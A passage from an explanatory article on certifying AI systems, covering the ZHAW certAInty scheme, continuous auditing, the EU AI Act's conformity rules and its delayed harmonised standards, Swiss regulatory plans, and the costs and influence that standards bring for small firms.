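ZHAW reports that CertX now bases its services on the scheme, which shows that a certifier found it usable, although CertX also helped write it. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), a testing company with its own audit catalogue for machine learning, observes that safety-critical uses of AI are increasing but practical certification schemes are still scarce. Firms have evidently been willing to adopt AI without certificates. Certification might still speed up adoption among cautious buyers such as hospitals, but that is a narrower claim than Chavarriaga's.

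### When the system changes

Even a demanding certificate describes the system only as it was when the certifier examined it. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* argues that one-off assessments are inadequate for systems that change quickly. The institute has an interest in making this argument because it is promoting an alternative, but the problem is easy to see. If the manufacturer retrains its skin system after certification, the hospital receives a model that the certifier never tested.

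The certAInty team automates the tests with MLOps practices. In the system Billeter, Denzel and colleagues built, a change to the model's code starts a new round of training and evaluation. A change to the data also makes the software produce new noisy samples for the robustness tests. The software stores every version with its results, so an auditor can trace when a weakness appeared. Developers can use the system to keep bad versions out of production, and certifiers can run it on their clients' models.

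This works well for changes that the developer makes, but less well when the conditions in which the model is used change. A hospital might buy a new camera or start seeing patients from a different population without anyone changing the code or the training data. The team wants monitoring to continue after deployment, but its demonstration covered only the stages up to model evaluation. Monitoring a skin system's accuracy in a hospital is also slow, because confirming a diagnosis may require a biopsy, and patients with apparently harmless moles may never have one.

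Automated tests do not renew a certificate by themselves. If the developer runs them, an independent body still has to check the results and decide which changes are large enough to require a new assessment. Forbidding changes avoids this difficulty, and Chavarriaga noted in ZHAW's *Improving the trustworthiness of critical systems with AI* that developers of safety-critical AI traditionally freeze a system after training and testing it. He wants to develop systems that can adapt and improve over time, and those will be harder to certify.

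In *Continuous Assessment Driven Requirements Elicitation For Trustworthy AI Systems*, Fedorova, Stefani and colleagues (2025), including Chavarriaga, object that most assessment frameworks are for finished systems, when ethical problems may be expensive to fix. Their method extends assessment to the design stage, but it does not keep an existing certificate up to date. It sorts concerns into those that are relevant now, those that will matter later and those that do not apply. They tried it during the design of an AI system to help manage railways, using the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI to draw up requirements.

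Standards bodies have begun to work on that problem. In January 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI announced a specification for automated, ongoing conformity assessment (ETSI, 2026). It allows for self-assessment, third-party assessment and certification, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*. An outside certifier could therefore use the method without having to rely on the manufacturer's own monitoring.

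### What the scheme leaves out

Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues left data governance, fairness and data privacy for later versions. The 2025 poster lists data governance and fairness, but not privacy, among the properties that the scheme can assess. It does not give the number of objectives for either. The team may therefore have added some of what was missing, but the poster gives too little detail to judge how a certifier would test a system for fairness.

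The omission mattered for the skin-lesion model, because the published results do not separate dark skin from light skin. Fairness is also hard to add, since experts do not all agree on how to measure it. A hospital might want the system to have the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate in two groups of patients, and also want a positive result to be equally reliable in both. If melanoma is more common in one group, a system that detects some melanomas and raises some false alarms cannot satisfy both demands, so someone has to choose between them before testing can begin.

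Human oversight and transparency are hard to automate for a different reason. Software can generate a SHAP map after every update, but a person has to decide whether it makes sense. Billeter, Denzel and colleagues warn that existing explanation methods either depend on human interpretation or may produce output irrelevant to human understanding. A certifier could instead watch doctors use the system and count how many of its mistakes they catch, but this would take far longer than an automated test.

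Large language models are harder to certify. The skin classifier chooses from a fixed set of diagnoses, so testers can mark each answer right or wrong and compare the result with the model's confidence. A chatbot that discusses a patient's mole might name the right condition, recommend the wrong treatment and phrase both differently the next time. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues acknowledge that such models are sometimes unpredictable and that the scheme needs new requirements, means of compliance and methods for them.

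Researchers outside the project have started work on this. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) describes a trial of continuous auditing on a system that answers questions about medical images, although its authors only partly applied the relevant guidelines. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (2026) proposes an automated framework that also covers the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. A certifier assessing a medical chatbot would still need experts to decide which answers are acceptable.

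## How standards relate to law and to company practice

The legal value of a certifier's decision to accept a medical chatbot's answers depends on the legislation behind it. Chavarriaga and his co-authors want standards to support binding law, not replace it. In their view, standards record good practice for meeting legal requirements and give a firm a basis for showing that it has complied. Transparency is one of their examples. An accident investigator may need an autonomous system's source code, while a user needs an explanation of what the system did. A law that simply requires transparency does not settle which of these the developer must provide.

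Laws and standards can both leave open which tests engineers should run. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and a standard may call for the provider to choose and document a suitable metric. Someone still has to choose the metric and the test photographs. Chavarriaga was referring to this gap when he described certAInty, in ZHAW's announcement, as "a methodological bridge between regulatory requirements and practical implementation".

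Chavarriaga wants the law to settle who pays when a system that passed its tests injures someone, including when the risk was unknown. Standards can contribute little on unknown risks because a committee can only write a test for a risk it knows about, so legislators have to choose who bears the loss. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability covers software, but a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may remove that defence.

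### What the AI Act offers firms that follow standards

The AI Act places many of its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are part of products, such as medical devices, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check. Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, including biometric identification, school admissions, hiring, credit scoring and border control.

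The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national bodies, for harmonised standards for these systems. It compares each standard with its request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that conforms to the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. A provider may ignore the standard but must then make its own case that, for instance, its system's accuracy is "appropriate".

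ZHAW announced that the Act "introduces mandatory certification for high-risk AI systems". Under Article 43, however, only some of these systems must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products under EU law. Providers assess the others themselves.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
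| Other listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the rules for that product | 2 August 2028 |

A company that makes software for sorting job applications therefore checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. It may buy a certificate to reassure customers, but the Act does not require one. The skin-reading system is different because EU medical-device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that helps doctors diagnose disease. A certAInty certificate could help the manufacturer prepare its evidence, but it could not replace the notified body's assessment. Under Article 39, certifiers established outside the EU, such as the Swiss company CertX, can act as notified bodies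 only if the EU has an agreement with their country.

McFadden, Jones and colleagues (2021) studied the Commission's draft in *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence*. They expected the presumption of conformity to give industry a strong incentive to follow European standards, and noted that in some cases it would let providers avoid an outside assessment. Under the adopted text, providers of biometric systems can gain this second benefit, but makers of hiring software gain only legal certainty because they need no outside assessment anyway.

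The dates in ZHAW's announcement are also outdated. ZHAW wrote that the Act would apply in full from 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, later moved the high-risk duties to the dates in the table.

### The delay to the European standards

The postponement happened partly because the standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked for them in May 2023, to be delivered by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and were still working on the rest. Following that standard brings the legal presumption only once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal.

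Even this standard had a difficult passage. Its draft failed a vote of CEN and CENELEC's national members that closed in January 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), for which the European Trade Union Confederation acts as secretariat. The draft had too few members in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population. It also attracted 1,288 comments. The newsletter gives the position of the other main drafts in February 2026:

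| Subject of the draft | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | With the Commission, before public consultation |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission, before public consultation |
| Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission |
| Bias | Under revision, due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
| Quality and governance of data | Under revision, due to go to the Commission by 15 June |

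The accuracy and robustness standard will matter most for certAInty's reliability tests. If it specifies metrics, the scheme will have to adopt them. If it only requires providers to choose suitable metrics, they will still need a selection like the one the certAInty team made.

In the meantime, firms may turn to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. It is not a candidate for harmonisation under the Act, as ETUC points out, so a firm certified to it would still have to show separately that it meets the Act's requirements. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It was directing them to a code of practice, which brings no presumption of conformity.

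Providers can comply with the EU's AI Act without using technical standards, which are voluntary. But the EU postponed binding duties under the Act partly because the standards were not ready, so the standards committees' timetable affected when people would gain the Act's protection.

### The Swiss plans

ZHAW expected Switzerland to introduce a framework similar to the EU's, but the government has since chosen a narrower approach. In early 2025, it decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which applies mainly to state bodies, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, an article from Bern University of Applied Sciences. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*, general rules will cover only areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination, and the government wants to make other changes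 sector by sector where possible.

The Federal Office of Justice is responsible for the bill, and the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) for voluntary measures, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence*. Thomas Schneider, OFCOM's deputy director, said in SATW's *Geneva as a stage* (2026) that the draft would focus on the public sector. Private firms would face binding measures, for example on transparency, where protecting fundamental rights required them.

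Schneider expected a draft for consultation by the end of 2026, and Chavarriaga assumed much the same in his article for small firms. But in October 2026 the government scheduled the consultation for spring 2027. OFCOM has meanwhile published a guide that companies and trade associations can use to write their own AI codes.

Industry standards belong to the voluntary part of the Swiss plan, so a firm that sells only in Switzerland would follow them because customers ask for it or because they help its engineers. But any firm that sells a high-risk system in the EU has to meet the AI Act, whatever the Swiss parliament decides.

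### The case for small firms

Small and medium-sized companies make up more than 99 per cent of Swiss businesses and provide two in three jobs, according to SATW. Many cannot judge how an AI system will perform in use. Some overestimate it and their pilot projects stall, while others underestimate it and never try it. SATW also lists unreliable output and unclear regulation among the obstacles.

Chavarriaga's article presents responsible AI as a way to overcome these problems, drawing on standards from ISO, the IEEE and CEN-CENELEC. The promised benefits include cheaper and simpler assessments, easier procurement, greater customer trust and faster entry to the market. Some of these are plausible. A small company that records its test results for every version of the skin system can give them to each hospital that asks, instead of starting again for every tender. If it finds out early that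 the system fails on phone photographs, it can fix the fault before an assessor discovers it and delays the launch.

The four questions he gives small firms can also serve as a first legal check. The problem the AI should solve largely determines whether the Act treats it as high-risk, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Asking which data the system uses leads the firm to the Act's rules on data quality. Deciding who is responsible includes working out whether the firm is the system's provider or only uses someone else's system, because providers have more duties. The hardest question for a company without its own specialists is how it will check quality, safety and benefit.

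SATW suggests that such companies try out their systems in the Canton of Zurich's Innovation Sandbox and turn to the Swiss AI Initiative for computing infrastructure. For frameworks to govern their AI, it points them to the European Trustworthy AI Association and to SCRAI, the Swiss Centre for Responsible AI. If SCRAI worked out once what a standard means for a typical small supplier, hundreds of firms would not each have to pay a consultant to do it. Chavarriaga co-founded SCRAI, so he has an interest in firms using it, although that does not make the advice wrong.

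The evidence for the benefits is thin. SATW's English version gives no figures for money saved, contracts won or months gained. McFadden and colleagues also expected standards to cut the cost of compliance significantly, but their desk study examined a draft law and relied partly on the Commission's own expectations. They reported a less encouraging precedent from medical devices, where the Commission had issued common specifications for a similar purpose. The Commission said these had improved patient safety, but some commentators complained that they had increased bureaucracy for manufacturers of single-use devices.

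CertX's experience could eventually provide better evidence. The company already offers evaluations based on certAInty, but ZHAW's announcement doesn't name any customers or give the number of certificates issued, and the construction-vehicle test it describes was part of the research project. To show that small firms benefit, CertX would need to publish what an assessment costs them and whether it helped them win business.

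### Cost

Standards are a heavier financial burden for small firms because much of the cost does not depend on a firm's size. Suppose buying the documents, training staff and preparing the evidence costs 50,000 francs. That is 5 per cent of revenue for a company with annual sales of one million francs, but 0.05 per cent for one with sales of 100 million. Access to the text alone can be expensive. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with people who draft the European AI standards, Gornet (2025) notes that harmonised standards are typically behind paywalls. She adds that this may change, because the EU's Court of Justice has found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing them.

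Defenders of standards can answer that the law creates most of this work. A provider of hiring software has to test and document it with or without a standard, and without one the provider must also work out what the authorities will accept. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, blames the Act itself for placing excessive demands on high-risk systems, and argues that the Omnibus only gave the EU more time. Under the Act, however, small providers can use a simplified form for technical documentation and should pay lower assessment fees. Most AI systems are not high-risk, so a bakery that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements can stop after the four questions.

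That answer works for exporters of high-risk systems. It is weaker for a Swiss firm that has no legal duty to fulfil but has a large customer whose contract requires it to meet a standard. The law does not impose the firm's cost of compliance, and there are no figures yet on the commercial benefits that would show whether that cost is worthwhile.

### Who has influence over the drafting

Gornet found that large multinational companies are over-represented in the European standards organisations and have considerable influence there. These companies can send teams of experts, while academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money to take part. Representation was also uneven in the IEEE's groups, but the consequences are greater in the European organisations because harmonised standards carry legal weight, and Gornet considers them often mandatory in practice.

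The companies' experts do not make the final decision. National members rejected the quality-management draft, and the Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard that does not fulfil its request. Trade unions and consumer groups also follow the work closely. The committee that drafts the AI standards surveyed its participants in spring 2025, and 146 of the 195 eligible people responded, although ETUC cautions that the answers may not be representative. Excluding large companies would create a different problem, because they employ many of the people who know how these systems fail.

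A vote at the end still does little to help someone who was absent when the committee chose its definitions. McFadden and colleagues recommended training for non-experts and early notice of planned standards, so that public-interest groups could join in time. In October 2026, the Commission proposed changes to make it easier for smaller firms to participate, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. The faster pace could reduce participation, because a volunteer from a patient group will find it harder to keep up than a company's full-time team.

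Outsiders also need to be able to see what the committees are doing, but ETUC notes that ongoing projects are confidential. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Technical committees and rights

A hiring system might recommend 30 per cent of the men who apply and 24 per cent of equally qualified women. Whether that difference is acceptable is a question about discrimination that cannot be settled by statistics alone. If a standard sets a permitted gap, the standards committee makes that decision without a democratic mandate. If the standard instead requires the provider to define and justify its own limit, the decision is made by a company with a commercial interest in selling the system.

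Gornet warns that many value choices end up in technical standards, even in definitions that look neutral. She also finds that standards organisations avoid the hardest choices by keeping their texts general, repeating the principles of ethics charters without making them precise enough to apply. A firm could therefore follow such a standard and learn little about what it has to do.

A harmonised standard does not replace the law on rights. The women who applied could still sue for discrimination, and Article 82 of the AI Act lets authorities order a provider to act when a system puts health or fundamental rights at risk despite complying with the Act. Article 41 also allows the Commission to write common specifications if standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. This supports Chavarriaga's view that standards need binding law alongside them. These protections are less useful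 to a rejected applicant who never learns that software sorted the applications, or who cannot afford a lawyer.

Legislators could reduce the problem by setting the permitted gap themselves and asking committees only how to measure it. Gornet proposes standards for particular uses, because requirements can be more specific when the technology and its context are known. A standard for hiring software could be much clearer than one for every kind of AI. But the committee would have to make more of the choices that the general standards avoid, so its membership would matter more.
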